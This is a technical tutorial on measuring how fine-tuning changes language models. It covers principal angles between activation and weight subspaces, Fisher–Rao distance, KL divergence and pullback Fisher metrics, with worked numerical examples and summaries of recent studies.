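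Measuring small angles requires high numerical precision because the cosine is almost flat near 0°. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, the largest number below 1 is about 0.996, the cosine of about 5°.

### Summarising the angles

With $k = 50$ there are 50 angles, which most studies summarize as a single number. The table shows five common summaries for two hypothetical changes with $k = 10$. In the first, fine-tuning keeps nine directions and replaces the tenth. In the second, it tilts the whole subspace so that all ten angles are 18.4°.

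| Summary | Formula | One direction replaced | All ten tilted by 18.4° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest angle | $\theta_k$ | 90° | 18.4° |
| Mean angle | $\frac{1}{k}\sum_i \theta_i$ | 9° | 18.4° |
| Chordal distance | $\sqrt{\sum_i \sin^2\theta_i}$ | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Geodesic distance | $\sqrt{\sum_i \theta_i^2}$ | 90° | 58° |
| Projector overlap | $\frac{1}{k}\sum_i \cos^2\theta_i$ | 0.90 | 0.90 |

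The tilt is the bigger change by mean angle, but the replacement is bigger by largest angle and by geodesic distance, the length of the shortest path between the subspaces. Chordal distance and projector overlap do not distinguish the two changes.

Projector overlap equals $\lVert U^\top V \rVert_F^2 / k$, so it can be computed without arccosines, but values near 1 are easy to misread. An overlap of 0.995 could mean that every angle is about 4°, or that one of 200 directions is now orthogonal to the original subspace and the rest are unchanged. Two random $k$-dimensional subspaces of a $d$-dimensional space have an average overlap of $k/d$, so the value expected by chance increases with $k$. One minus the overlap is the squared chordal distance divided by $k$, and like 1 − CKA it violates the triangle inequality.

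Measures with similar names can summarize the angles differently. *Collaborative and Efficient Fine-tuning* (Magakyan, Reisizadeh and colleagues, 2026) uses the square root of projector overlap, which would be 0.95 for both changes in the table. *Internal Flow Signatures for Self-Checking and Refinement in LLMs* (Jeong, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tracks subspaces from layer to layer within one model. It uses $\lVert UU^\top - VV^\top \rVert_2$, the largest factor by which the difference between the two projectors can scale a vector's length. For subspaces of equal dimension, this is the sine of the largest angle.

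### Changes that the angles miss

The angles depend on the activations only through their covariance matrix. Suppose fine-tuning shuffled a layer's activations among the probe inputs. The covariance matrix would stay the same, so every principal angle would be 0° even though the layer represented the inputs differently, while debiased CKA would be close to zero.

The angles also don't depend on how variance is spread within the subspace. If fine-tuning changed the variances of two components from 100 and 10 to 10 and 100, the angles at $k = 2$ would still be 0°. Centring removes any shift that all inputs share, as it does in CKA.

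The angles depend only on the top $k$ components. If fine-tuning adds a low-variance feature, the angles don't reflect it until its variance exceeds that of the $k$-th component. The feature then displaces that component and one angle jumps, perhaps to 90°, even if the feature grew gradually.

Principal angles, however, treat the top $k$ directions equally, whereas CKA weights components by their squared variance. Suppose a layer has three components of variance 100, 10 and 1, and fine-tuning moves the weakest into a previously unused direction while every input keeps its score on that component. At $k = 3$ the angles are 0°, 0° and 90°, while CKA is exactly 1.

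This comparison assumes that the two models share coordinates, because $U^\top V$ multiplies coordinate 17 of one model by coordinate 17 of the other. In the first section's example of a 90-degree rotation that left the outputs unchanged, the top component rotates with the cloud, so the angle at $k = 1$ is 90°. The angles would therefore be close to meaningless for separately trained networks. Aligning the networks with a Procrustes rotation first would not help much, since it would remove much of the rotation that the angles are supposed to measure. A fine-tuned model starts with its base model's coordinates, so comparing the two directly is reasonable unless training is long enough for the fine-tuned model to lose them.

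### Instability when variances are close

The most serious problem is that a tiny change in a layer can produce a large angle. Suppose the base model's activations have variances of 1.01 and 1.00 along two coordinates and no covariance, so the top component is the first axis. Fine-tuning introduces a covariance of 0.01:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.01 & 0 \\ 0 & 1.00 \end{pmatrix} \;\rightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 1.01 & 0.01 \\ 0.01 & 1.00 \end{pmatrix}$$

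For a 2 × 2 covariance matrix with variances $a > c$ and covariance $b$, the top component makes an angle $\theta$ with the first axis, where $\tan 2\theta = 2b/(a - c)$. Here $\tan 2\theta = 0.02/0.01 = 2$, so $\theta = 31.7°$. With variances of 2 and 1, the same covariance of 0.01 would give $\tan 2\theta = 0.02$ and an angle of only 0.6°.

In the first case the cloud is almost round, so its longest axis is poorly defined and a slight change can rotate it by a large angle. At $k = 2$ the angles are 0° in both cases, because the two components together span the same plane before and after the change. The same holds in a layer with more coordinates if the change only mixes the first two and the other variances are well below 1.

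The Davis–Kahan theorem, which Chandler Davis and William Kahan published in 1970, puts a general limit on this effect. Let $\lambda_1 \geq \lambda_2 \geq \dots$ be the variances of the base model's components, and let $E$ be the difference between the two covariance matrices. A common simplified form of the theorem is

$$\sin\theta_k \leq \frac{2\lVert E \rVert_2}{\lambda_k - \lambda_{k+1}}$$

where $\lVert E \rVert_2$ is the greatest factor by which $E$ stretches any vector. Only the gap between the last component inside the subspace and the first one outside it appears in the denominator, so close variances within the top $k$ do no harm. In the example, $\lVert E \rVert_2$ is 0.01. With variances of 2 and 1, the bound on the sine is 0.02, which limits the angle to 1.1°. With variances of 1.01 and 1.00 the bound is 2, and since no sine exceeds 1, it rules nothing out.

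A small gap allows a large angle but does not guarantee one, because the change may not mix the components on either side of the gap. When the angle is large and the gap is small, it is useful to compare how much of the fine-tuned model's variance the base model's top-$k$ subspace captures with how much the fine-tuned model's own top-$k$ subspace captures. In the near-round example, the variance is 1.01 along the old top direction and 1.016 along the new one, which is the largest possible. The old direction therefore captures 99.4% as much variance as the new one, despite the angle of 31.7° between them.

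### Comparing subspaces instead of single components

Comparing components one at a time creates further false drift because a principal component has no preferred sign. If $v$ is a solution, so is $-v$, and software may return either. Tozzi (2026), in *Fubini-Study geometry of representation drift in high-dimensional data*, measured this effect on small images of handwritten digits, not network activations. Tozzi slid a window along the dataset, computed the first principal component in each of 32 windows, and added up the angles between successive components. The total was 51.15 radians when sign differences were included and 14.72 when they were ignored. The second total uses the Fubini–Study distance, $\arccos|v^\top w|$, which treats $v$ and $-v$ as the same and is the principal angle for $k = 1$.

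The sign flipped 17 times, so each flip added about 2.1 radians on average. Tozzi describes the increments as close to $\pi$ (3.1 radians), but a flip adds that much only if the component has not otherwise moved. If the true angle is $\varphi$, a flip makes it appear as $\pi - \varphi$, which adds $\pi - 2\varphi$. The average of 2.1 implies that the components also turned by about 29° at those steps, but more than two-thirds of the apparent drift was still an artefact.

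Components can also swap places when their singular values are close, because a slight change can reverse their order, as Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) point out in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*. If the first two swap, the angle between the first vector before training and the first vector afterwards is near 90°, although little has changed. Principal angles avoid both problems because flipping, reordering or rotating the columns of $U$ within their subspace leaves that subspace the same. They do not help when the $k$-th component swaps with the next one, since that swap changes which directions are in the subspace.

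### Choosing k

A common rule is to keep enough components to reach a fixed share of the total variance. *CERSA* (Ge, Geng and colleagues, 2026) applies such a rule to weight matrices, keeping the fewest singular vectors that account for 90% to 95% of the sum of squared singular values. In ViT-Large, an image model, the number needed grew from the lower to the upper layers and was smaller in the attention matrices than in the feed-forward ones. With a rule like this, layers usually end up with different values of $k$ and therefore different chance levels of overlap, which makes their angles hard to compare.

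The rule also ignores gaps between variances. Suppose a layer has components with variances of 50 and 20, followed by six of 5 each. Reaching 90% of the variance takes six components, but the cut-off then falls among equal variances, so the top-6 subspace is arbitrary. At $k = 2$ the gap is 15, and a change with $\lVert E \rVert_2 = 0.5$ could turn the subspace by at most 3.8°. However, $k = 2$ leaves out 30% of the variance. If the research question concerns that 30%, no choice of $k$ solves the problem, and another measure may be more suitable.

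It is best to plot the base model's variances from largest to smallest, choose a $k$ just before a clear drop, and use the same $k$ for the fine-tuned model. Repeating the calculation for neighbouring values shows whether the result depends on the choice of $k$. The number of inputs also limits $k$, because 290 probe texts give at most 289 components after centring.

### Activation subspaces in Llama-3-8B

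In *ZO-Act*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how far activation subspaces moved when they fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta. They trained it for three epochs (passes through the data) on RTE, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. At layers 0, 15 and 31, they recorded the inputs to the query matrix, one of the weight matrices in attention, and computed the projector overlap between the top-$k$ subspaces before and after training. The overlap was close to 1 at all three layers for $k = 1$, and slightly lower but still high for $k = 32$.

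Chance cannot explain the result for $k = 32$, because two random subspaces of that size in the model's 4,096-dimensional layers would have an overlap of about 0.008. The result for $k = 1$ is weaker evidence, because Dong and colleagues do not mention centring the activations. Without centring, the top singular vector points roughly towards the average activation whenever that average is large compared with the spread, so the overlap may mostly reflect an average that kept its direction. The result for layer 0 is unsurprising, because the query matrix there receives normalised token embeddings that no earlier layer has processed.

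Dong and colleagues wanted to know whether they could compute a subspace once and keep it fixed throughout training. High overlap is good evidence that they could, but it is not evidence that the layers represented the sentences in the same way afterwards, because the representations could have moved a long way within a stable subspace.

### Subspaces of weight matrices

Several recent studies apply the same calculation to weights. The singular value decomposition of a weight matrix, $W = P \Sigma R^\top$, gives output directions (the columns of $P$, or left singular vectors), input directions (the columns of $R$, or right singular vectors), and singular values, which are the factors by which $W$ scales each input direction when mapping it to its output direction. Computing the angles between the top singular subspaces of $W$ before and after fine-tuning requires no probe inputs.

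Jin and colleagues used this decomposition to compare supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for correct ones. They trained a LLaMA and a Qwen model on a card game in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in a test of generalisation. Accuracy on this test peaked early in supervised fine-tuning and then fell, and reinforcement learning afterwards restored part of the lost accuracy.

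To find out what caused the fall, Jin and colleagues took the final supervised model and restored either the singular values or the singular vectors from the earlier peak. Restoring the vectors changed accuracy much more than restoring the values, which made almost no difference. In LLaMA, restoring the top 768 vectors recovered some of the lost generalisation. They conclude that rotation of the singular vectors matters more than changes in the singular values.

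This experiment does not isolate rotation as a special cause. Training changed the singular values by no more than about 0.005, so a matrix with its old vectors and new values is almost identical to the old matrix, and restoring all the vectors comes close to undoing the training. Nearly all the change was in the vectors, which is unsurprising for a small update to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. When the update is written in terms of the matrix's own singular vectors, only the 4,096 diagonal entries, out of about 16.8 million, affect the singular values to a first approximation. The rest turn the vectors, so almost any small update will look like a rotation.

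The angles do not distinguish the two kinds of training. For the key matrix in layer 0, another of the attention matrices, Jin and colleagues kept all the singular vectors and found that the angles rose smoothly from 25–30° to 90°, and that the curves for supervised and reinforcement learning coincided. The reinforcement-learning run started from the final supervised model, so both curves include everything that supervised training changed. The angles are also similar to those expected by chance. A key matrix of LLaMA's size has 1,024 rows and 4,096 columns, and the input subspaces of two unrelated random matrices of that size would have angles from about 30° to 90°. Without a control, the curves therefore provide little evidence about what fine-tuning did.

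Another analysis in the same study shows how much can depend on $k$:

| Top input directions compared | Rotation from supervised training | Rotation reported for the reinforcement-learning stage |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.69° | 0.92° |
| 384 | 0.88° | 1.00° |
| 512 | 13.93° | 1.03° |

Up to 384 directions, reinforcement learning rotates the subspace slightly more than supervised training does. At 512, supervised training rotates it more than 13 times as much as reinforcement learning. Enlarging both subspaces can't increase the existing angles, so the jump must come from the 128 added directions. It could reflect a real difference between the methods or come from crowded singular values near the cut-off, and the angles alone are not enough to tell which.

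*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests whether limiting rotation preserves general abilities. The method penalizes changes during training in how each matrix maps its top 768 input directions to its top 768 output directions. In three Llama and Qwen models trained on mathematics, the penalty reduced the mean angle between the top 512 output directions before and after training. It limits mixing among the top 768 directions, which is part of what the angles between the top 512 measure, but it does not cover changes that turn the whole 768-dimensional subspace towards the remaining directions.

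The penalty had a modest benefit. On six benchmarks outside mathematics, the average score of the smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, fell from 47.3 to 41.1 after ordinary fine-tuning and to 42.8 with the penalty. For Qwen2.5-7B, the corresponding scores were 54.1, 52.7 and 53.4. Average scores in mathematics were slightly higher with the penalty for all three models.

Ge and colleagues propose that fine-tuning may change individual singular vectors while leaving the span of the top ones unchanged. Their training method enforces this by discarding the weaker directions, freezing the rest, and training only a small matrix that recombines them. Image models trained this way performed well, and lowering the retained share from 95% to 90% reduced accuracy by about 0.3% on average across three datasets. A model can therefore adapt without leaving the original subspace, but these results don't establish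 that ordinary fine-tuning stays within it.

Magakyan and colleagues compare the LoRA updates themselves. They trained separate updates for six small tasks and found relatively high overlap between the output subspaces of updates for similar tasks, such as counting the letters and counting the numbers in a list. Such overlap shows that two updates write to similar directions, but it does not measure how far either one moved the base model.

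### From weight rotation to representations

A matrix's output depends on its inputs as well as its weights, so rotated weights are not enough to show that a model's representations have rotated. If the inputs to a weight matrix $W$ have covariance $C$, the outputs have covariance $WCW^\top$. Suppose $W$ doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged, and its inputs have variances of 9 and 1. The outputs have variances of 36 and 1, so their top principal component is the first axis. If fine-tuning changes an earlier layer so that the input variances become 1 and 9, the output variances become 4 and 9. The top component has turned by 90°, although $W$ has not changed.

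Weights can also rotate with little effect on activations. Dong and colleagues show that changing a matrix along input directions where the activations are weak barely affects its output. A rotation in one matrix can also cancel a rotation in the next, as in the reparameterised networks of the first section. In *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025) apply this cancellation to two consecutive matrices with no nonlinearity between them, and note that it rotates the singular vectors of both. The value and output matrices within an attention head form such a pair, but the feed-forward matrices do not, because a nonlinear gate acts on each coordinate between them.

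The same paper argues that training favours these cancelling rotations because they add little to the penalty that weight decay places on large weights. This is doubtful, because the gradient of the task loss has no component along rotations that leave the outputs unchanged. The possibility of such rotations therefore does not explain the rotations the studies observed.

*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* measures the distance between the two models' average activations over the prompts in each benchmark, and concludes that stability in the weights carries over to the representations. This distance captures only the shared shift that centring removes, so it doesn't show whether the main directions of activity turned.

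Even the shift in average activations did not reliably track the loss of ability. Dynamic Fine-Tuning, one of the comparison methods, gives less weight to answer tokens to which the model assigns low probability. In Qwen2.5-3B, it often shifted the average activations further than the other methods, yet its average score outside mathematics was 43.8, compared with 42.8 for the rotation-preserving method. However, it came last on the same benchmarks when a question counted as solved if any of four attempts was correct.

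Angles between weight subspaces can help locate the matrices that fine-tuning changed. But showing that the main directions of activity rotated requires activations recorded from both models on the same probe set.

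## Comparing output probabilities with Fisher distance

Fisher distance compares the two models' next-token probabilities. CKA and principal angles compare a layer's activations, which can change a lot without changing the model's predictions.

### The square-root map

Write $p_i$ for the probability that the base model gives to token $i$, and $q_i$ for the probability that the fine-tuned model gives to it. Simply subtracting them would treat a fall from 0.51 to 0.50 like a fall from 0.011 to 0.001, although the second makes a token eleven times rarer. The Fisher information metric, a standard tool in statistics, measures a tiny change by the average squared relative change, with each token weighted by its probability:

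$$ds^2 = \sum_i p_i \left(\frac{dp_i}{p_i}\right)^2 = \sum_i \frac{(dp_i)^2}{p_i}$$

This gives the length of an infinitesimal step. The distance between two distributions is the sum of these lengths along the shortest path between them. That path is easy to find if we replace each probability with its square root, $u_i = \sqrt{p_i}$. Jukić and Titov (2026) give the derivation in *Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization*. Since $du_i = dp_i / (2\sqrt{p_i})$, we have $(dp_i)^2/p_i = 4(du_i)^2$, so $ds$ is twice the ordinary length of the step in the new coordinates.

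Because probabilities sum to 1, the squares of the $u_i$ sum to 1, so every distribution becomes a point on a sphere of radius 1. The shortest path between two points on a sphere is an arc, and on this sphere its length equals the angle between the points. The cosine of that angle is the dot product $\sum_i \sqrt{p_i}\sqrt{q_i}$. Doubling the angle gives the Fisher–Rao distance:

$$d(p, q) = 2 \arccos \sum_i \sqrt{p_i q_i}$$

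*On Closed-Form Expressions for the Fisher-Rao Distance* (2023) uses $2\sqrt{p_i}$ instead, which puts the points on a sphere of radius 2, so the arc length doesn't need to be doubled. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and has a maximum of $\pi$, reached when no token has a positive probability in both. Since it is the length of a shortest path, it is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality.

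Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, the base model gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the fine-tuned model gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Multiplying each token's two probabilities, taking the square roots and adding them gives $\sqrt{0.42} + \sqrt{0.06} + \sqrt{0.01} \approx 0.993$. The Fisher distance is twice the arccosine of this sum, or about 0.236.

The arccosine causes the same rounding problem here as for small principal angles. In bfloat16, the sum in this example could only round to 0.992 or 0.996, giving a distance of 0.25 or 0.18. An equivalent formula, $d = 4 \arcsin\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \sqrt{p} - \sqrt{q} \rVert\right)$, is much less affected because it starts from the differences between the square roots.

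### KL divergence and rare tokens

The most common way to compare two models' predictions is KL divergence, $\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln(p_i/q_i)$. In the three-token example it is 0.027, and half the squared Fisher distance is 0.028. Jukić and Titov show that when $q$ is near $p$, both quantities have the same leading term, $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i (q_i - p_i)^2/p_i$, as does $\text{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$. For small changes, $d^2/2 \approx \text{KL}$, so it makes little difference which one a researcher reports.

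They diverge when the change is larger relative to the probabilities. The table shows three changes in a distribution with two outcomes, such as whether a reply begins with a particular word.

| Probability of the first outcome, base → fine-tuned | Fisher distance | KL(base ‖ fine-tuned) | KL(fine-tuned ‖ base) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.020 | 0.00020 | 0.00020 |
| 0.0001 → 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.0095 | 0.036 |
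| 0.000001 → 0.0001 | 0.018 | 0.00009 | 0.00036 |

The first two changes add about the same amount of probability, but the second is nine times as large by Fisher distance. This sensitivity to rare outcomes is useful if fine-tuning makes a model give a harmful reply once in a hundred attempts instead of once in ten thousand. But a token that rises from almost nothing to a probability of $\varepsilon$ adds a Fisher distance of only about $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so the last change, also a hundredfold increase, adds slightly less distance than the move from 0.50 to 0.51.

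In the second row, one direction of KL is almost four times the other. KL(base ‖ fine-tuned) weights each token by its probability in the base model, so a token that the base model almost never produces adds little, even if fine-tuning has made it common. KL(fine-tuned ‖ base) weights by the fine-tuned model's probabilities, so the same token counts for more. Fisher distance is symmetric, so there is no direction to choose. It also stays finite when one model gives zero probability to a token that the other might produce, while KL can become infinite.

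Comparing logits, the raw scores that enter the softmax, would be a poor substitute for either measure. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) uses the example of a model that splits its prediction evenly between "cup" and "glass". Raising the logit for "cup" by 0.2 and lowering the one for "glass" by 0.2 moves their probabilities to 0.60 and 0.40, a KL divergence of 0.02. The same change to two tokens that each have a probability of one in a million moves the logits just as far, but the KL divergence is about 0.00000004. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens or more, nearly all of which are implausible after any given text, a distance between logits mostly reflects changes to implausible tokens, which have little effect on the output probabilities.

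### Chentsov's theorem

The usual argument for choosing Fisher distance over the many other measures of difference between two distributions is a theorem by Nikolai Chentsov. *Chentsov's theorem for exponential families* (2017) states that, for distributions over a finite number of outcomes, the Fisher information metric is the only metric, up to a constant scale factor, that stays the same under every sufficient statistic. A sufficient statistic is a summary of the outcome that loses no information about which distribution produced it.

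For example, suppose the first token in the three-token vocabulary has two spellings, "grey" and "gray", and both models divide its probability between them 60 to 40. The base model's probabilities become 0.42, 0.28, 0.2 and 0.1, and the fine-tuned model's become 0.36, 0.24, 0.3 and 0.1. The spelling gives no clue about which model wrote it, so a good measure should not depend on whether we list the spellings separately. Fisher distance is 0.236 either way, but the straight-line distance between the probabilities falls from 0.141 to 0.123 when we list the spellings separately.

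Merging outcomes can also lose information. If we merged the first two tokens of the original vocabulary, both models would have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the distance would be zero. *Information geometry and sufficient statistics* (2012) relates the theorem to this kind of loss: the Fisher metric is also the only one, up to a constant, that never increases under random or deterministic processing of the outcomes.

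The theorem gives no reason to prefer Fisher distance to KL divergence. It concerns only infinitesimal changes, where KL has the same form, and KL also passes the "grey" and "gray" test. The theorem also applies only to probability distributions, so it does not show that outputs are the right thing to compare. Because Fisher distance does not depend on how we label the outcomes, it cannot take their meaning into account. If the starting probabilities are the same, moving a given amount of probability from "cup" to "glass" produces the same Fisher distance as moving it from "safe" to "unsafe".

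### From many predictions to one number

Each calculation so far compares two predictions. To compare two versions of a model, a researcher has to average the results over many predictions. This requires choosing the prompts, the positions within each text, and which model writes the text.

The average distance can miss almost any change if few of the prompts reveal it. Suppose fine-tuning makes a model answer dangerous requests that it used to refuse. The distance at the first word of the reply might be close to 3 for those requests and zero for everything else. With ten such requests among 1,000 prompts, the average is 0.03, about the same as if every prediction had shifted by a percentage point or two. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines the loss of a skill, such as refusing harmful requests, by the KL divergence on prompts that exercise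 that skill, and notes that these prompts may differ greatly from the fine-tuning data.

The simplest place to compare the two models' predictions is the end of the prompt, where both predict the first token of the reply. This needs only one run of each model, but many replies begin with the same few words whatever follows. The alternative is to have one model write a reply, feed that reply to both models, and compare their predictions at every position.

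The Fisher distances along a reply depend on which model wrote it. Suppose the base model would comply with a request that the fine-tuned model refuses. The two models differ sharply at the first token. If the distances are measured on the fine-tuned model's refusal, the base model will probably also predict the rest of the refusal once it has read "I'm sorry, but", so the remaining distances will be small. If they are measured on the base model's compliant reply, the fine-tuned model may also predict the rest of that reply, or it may keep giving a high probability to breaking off, which would make the distances large. It is sensible to calculate the distances on both replies.

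KL divergence has the advantage that it can be summed over positions to compare whole replies. If the base model writes the replies, summing KL(base ‖ fine-tuned) over all positions in each reply and averaging over many replies estimates the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over whole replies. Fisher distance has no corresponding rule, so averaging it over positions does not give the distance between those distributions.

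Averages over positions can also hide how the change is distributed. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B, a language model from Alibaba, with two versions fine-tuned with reinforcement learning to solve mathematical problems. The fine-tuned models wrote solutions to competition problems, and at every token the team measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between each fine-tuned model's predictions and the base model's. This is a symmetric measure related to KL, and it is about an eighth of the squared Fisher distance when changes are small. The divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions for one version and more than 98% for the other. It tended to be highest at the start of a solution and rose slightly again near the end.

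These rare changes accounted for the improvement in accuracy. When the Qwen Pilot Team replaced a small fraction of the base model's tokens with tokens from the fine-tuned model during generation, accuracy rose towards the fine-tuned model's level. Inserting a similarly small number of the base model's tokens into the fine-tuned model's solutions lowered accuracy to the base model's level. Supervised fine-tuning of the same model changed its predictions much more widely.

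A mean Fisher distance would not distinguish these patterns. If 2% of positions have a distance of 1 and the rest have zero, the mean is 0.02, the same as if the probability at every position had moved from 0.50 to 0.51. The root mean square (the square root of the average squared distance) is 0.14 in the first case and 0.02 in the second. Both averages obey the triangle inequality. Reporting the share of positions above some threshold, or a few percentiles, would show the difference more plainly.

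When the vocabulary is large, researchers may also keep only the most likely tokens. Jukić and Titov use the 1,024 most likely from each model they compare and rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. At the positions that mattered most for their training, these tokens held over 99.9% of the probability in the distribution that the model was learning to match. But Picozzi, working mostly with smaller models and ordinary text, found that the top 512 tokens held only 90% on average. If two models gave those tokens identical probabilities but put the other 10% on entirely different tokens, the true distance would be 0.90, but a calculation using only the top tokens would give zero. When storing all the probabilities is impractical, it is safer to combine the discarded ones into a single "other" category than to rescale. Combining outcomes never increases the distance, so the result is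 a lower bound on the true distance.

Jukić and Titov provide some evidence that the averaged distance measures a useful kind of change. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematical problems to match the predictions it makes when it can also see a worked solution, and tested penalties that keep the model close to a recent checkpoint. The Fisher penalty was the squared distance averaged over positions in the model's own solutions. The base model averaged 51.9% accuracy on four other mathematics benchmarks. After training with a standard optimiser, average accuracy was 52.4% without a penalty, 54.8% with a penalty on changes in the weights, and 56.7% with the Fisher penalty.

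However, a smaller distance was not always better. Their full method, which also uses a different optimiser, updates the reference checkpoint every 64 steps. Keeping the base model as the reference throughout reduced the drift further but lowered accuracy from 60.5% to 55.6% on those benchmarks, and from 82.7% to 71.8% on problems like those used in training.

### Output geometry across separately trained models

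Fisher distance can also compare models with different architectures or vocabularies, by measuring distances between each model's own predictions for different texts. Picozzi did this for every pair among 200 sentence openings, in each of ten models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters, then ranked the pairs by distance and compared the rankings across models. The average rank correlation between models was 0.88. With cosine distance between activations instead, it was 0.62 for a middle layer and 0.61 for the last layer.

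So separately trained models are more alike in which texts produce similar predictions than in which texts produce similar activations. This is not very surprising, since training pushes all their predictions towards the actual distribution of the next word but doesn't directly push their activations towards a common target. The comparison also changes both the part of the network and the type of distance. It includes no pairs of base and fine-tuned models. Such pairs begin with identical activations, so they may not show a gap this large.

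A high rank correlation doesn't mean that the predictions are close, either. For pairs of models with the same vocabulary, Picozzi gives the typical straight-line distance on the sphere between their predictions for the same prompt as 0.30 to 0.71. That corresponds to a Fisher distance of 0.60 to 1.45, far more than in the three-token example. Two models can therefore differ substantially on every prompt and still arrange the prompts in much the same way. To find out how much fine-tuning changed a model's predictions, one should compare the predictions prompt by prompt.

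### Other quantities named after Fisher

Several other quantities in the literature on fine-tuning share the name, and three of them are built from the same Fisher information.

| Quantity | Calculated from | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher distance | Two models' predictions for the same text | How much the prediction changed |
| Pullback Fisher metric | One model, at one layer and one text | How much a small change in the activations would change the prediction |
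| Fisher matrix over weights | One model and a set of prompts | How much a small change in the weights would change the predictions |
| Fisher alignment of output heads | Training examples from two tasks | How similar the directions are in which the tasks push the output head's weights |

Fisher's discriminant ratio, a different measure from Fisher distance, divides the separation between two groups' averages by the spread within each group. It has no direct connection with output probabilities.

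### Measuring a hidden layer by its effect on the output

The pullback Fisher metric assigns a length to a change in a hidden layer according to how much the change would alter the output. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, derive it in two steps. Let $h$ be the activations at the chosen layer and $\delta h$ a small change to them. The change reaches the end of the network as approximately $J\,\delta h$, where $J$ is the Jacobian from the chosen layer to the final activations. A matrix $H$ then describes how sensitive the output probabilities are to the final activations. The output head has one row of weights for each token, and $H$ is the covariance of these rows, weighted by the tokens' current probabilities. Together,

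$$\text{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta h^\top G\, \delta h, \qquad G = J^\top H J$$

Suppose the final layer of the earlier model, which is undecided between "cup" and "glass", has two coordinates. The head's row for "cup" is (1, 0) and its row for "glass" is (−1, 0), so the covariance $H$ has a 1 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere. If the later layers double the first coordinate of $h$ and triple the second, $G$ has a 4 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere. Adding 0.1 to the first coordinate of $h$ gives a predicted KL divergence of $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 4 \times 0.1^2 = 0.02$, which matches the value calculated earlier. A change of any size to the second coordinate has zero length under $G$, so it does not affect the predicted KL divergence.

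Reparameterising the hidden layer changes $G$ but not the lengths measured with it, so it cannot distort this metric as it can CKA and principal angles. But $G$ is computed from a single model, so comparing two versions requires choosing a change $\delta h$ to measure. One option is the difference between the fine-tuned and base activations for the same input. If this difference is small, the formula estimates how much it would change the output of the base model's later layers.

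Picozzi tested the formula by making small changes to the activations at a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through 11 language models. Across 99 measurements, the ratio of actual to predicted KL divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224. The close match is mainly a check on the calculation, because the formula must hold for small enough changes.

A harder test used larger changes of a kind that researchers often make. A sparse autoencoder breaks a layer's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Picozzi switched off active features one at a time, 303 times in all, and ranked them by how much the output changed. The metric's prediction had a rank correlation of 0.997 with this ranking, compared with 0.896 for a prediction based on how active each feature was.

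Wang and colleagues used the metric $G$ to design steering vectors that change a verb's form while disturbing other predictions as little as possible. When they replaced $G$ with straight-line distance and kept the change in the verb equal, the disturbance increased by a median factor of 1.3 in GPT-2 Small, 1.8 in Llama-3-8B and 2.5 in Qwen3-8B.

The metric at the starting point can be a poor guide to large changes. In *Prompt Geometry*, Cavanagh, Hirst and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 messages to an imaginary bank's chatbot and made 50 versions of each by replacing one token. They carried the metric back to the input, where each token is a vector, and tested whether it could rank the edits by how much they changed the first token of the reply. The table gives the average rank correlation with the true change, over all pairs of versions of a message.

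| Way of measuring the edit | Qwen3-0.6B | GPT-2 Small |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance between input vectors | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Fisher metric at one of the two prompts | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Average of the Fisher metric at both prompts | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Fisher metric added up along the straight path between them | 0.84 | 0.91 |

Cavanagh and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.22 for Qwen when they considered only edits of the original message and used only the metric at that message. This was about the same as the 0.21 for straight-line distance. Replacing a whole token is too big a step for a local approximation. Halfway between two tokens, the metric gave typical lengths about 1.6 times as large as at the ends for Qwen, and around four times as large for GPT-2. One edit changed "you" to "Vous", which made the model reply in French. This edit was the most disruptive of the 50 made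 to its message, but the metric at the original message ranked it 26th.

Adding up the metric along the path solves most of this problem, but it requires running the edited prompt, and a single ordinary run of that prompt gives the exact change in output. Likewise, someone who has both the original and fine-tuned models can calculate the Fisher distance between their outputs directly, without approximation. The pullback metric is worth the extra computation when the goal is to find which part of a hidden layer's change affects the output.

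### Fisher matrices over weights

The same construction works for the weights. Springer and colleagues write $F$ for the Fisher matrix, which has one row and one column for every weight in the network. Each entry is the product of the log-probability's derivatives with respect to the two corresponding weights, averaged over a set of prompts and the model's own responses to them. For a small change in the weights, $\Delta\theta$, the average KL divergence on those prompts is approximately $\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta$.

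Suppose a model has only two weights, and $F$ is a diagonal matrix with entries 100 and 0.01. Changing the first weight by 0.01 or the second by 1 gives the same KL divergence, 0.005, although the second change is a hundred times as large. The size of a weight update is therefore a poor measure of its effect. $F$ also depends on the prompts used to compute it, so the same update can look harmless on mathematics problems and damaging on requests that the model should refuse.

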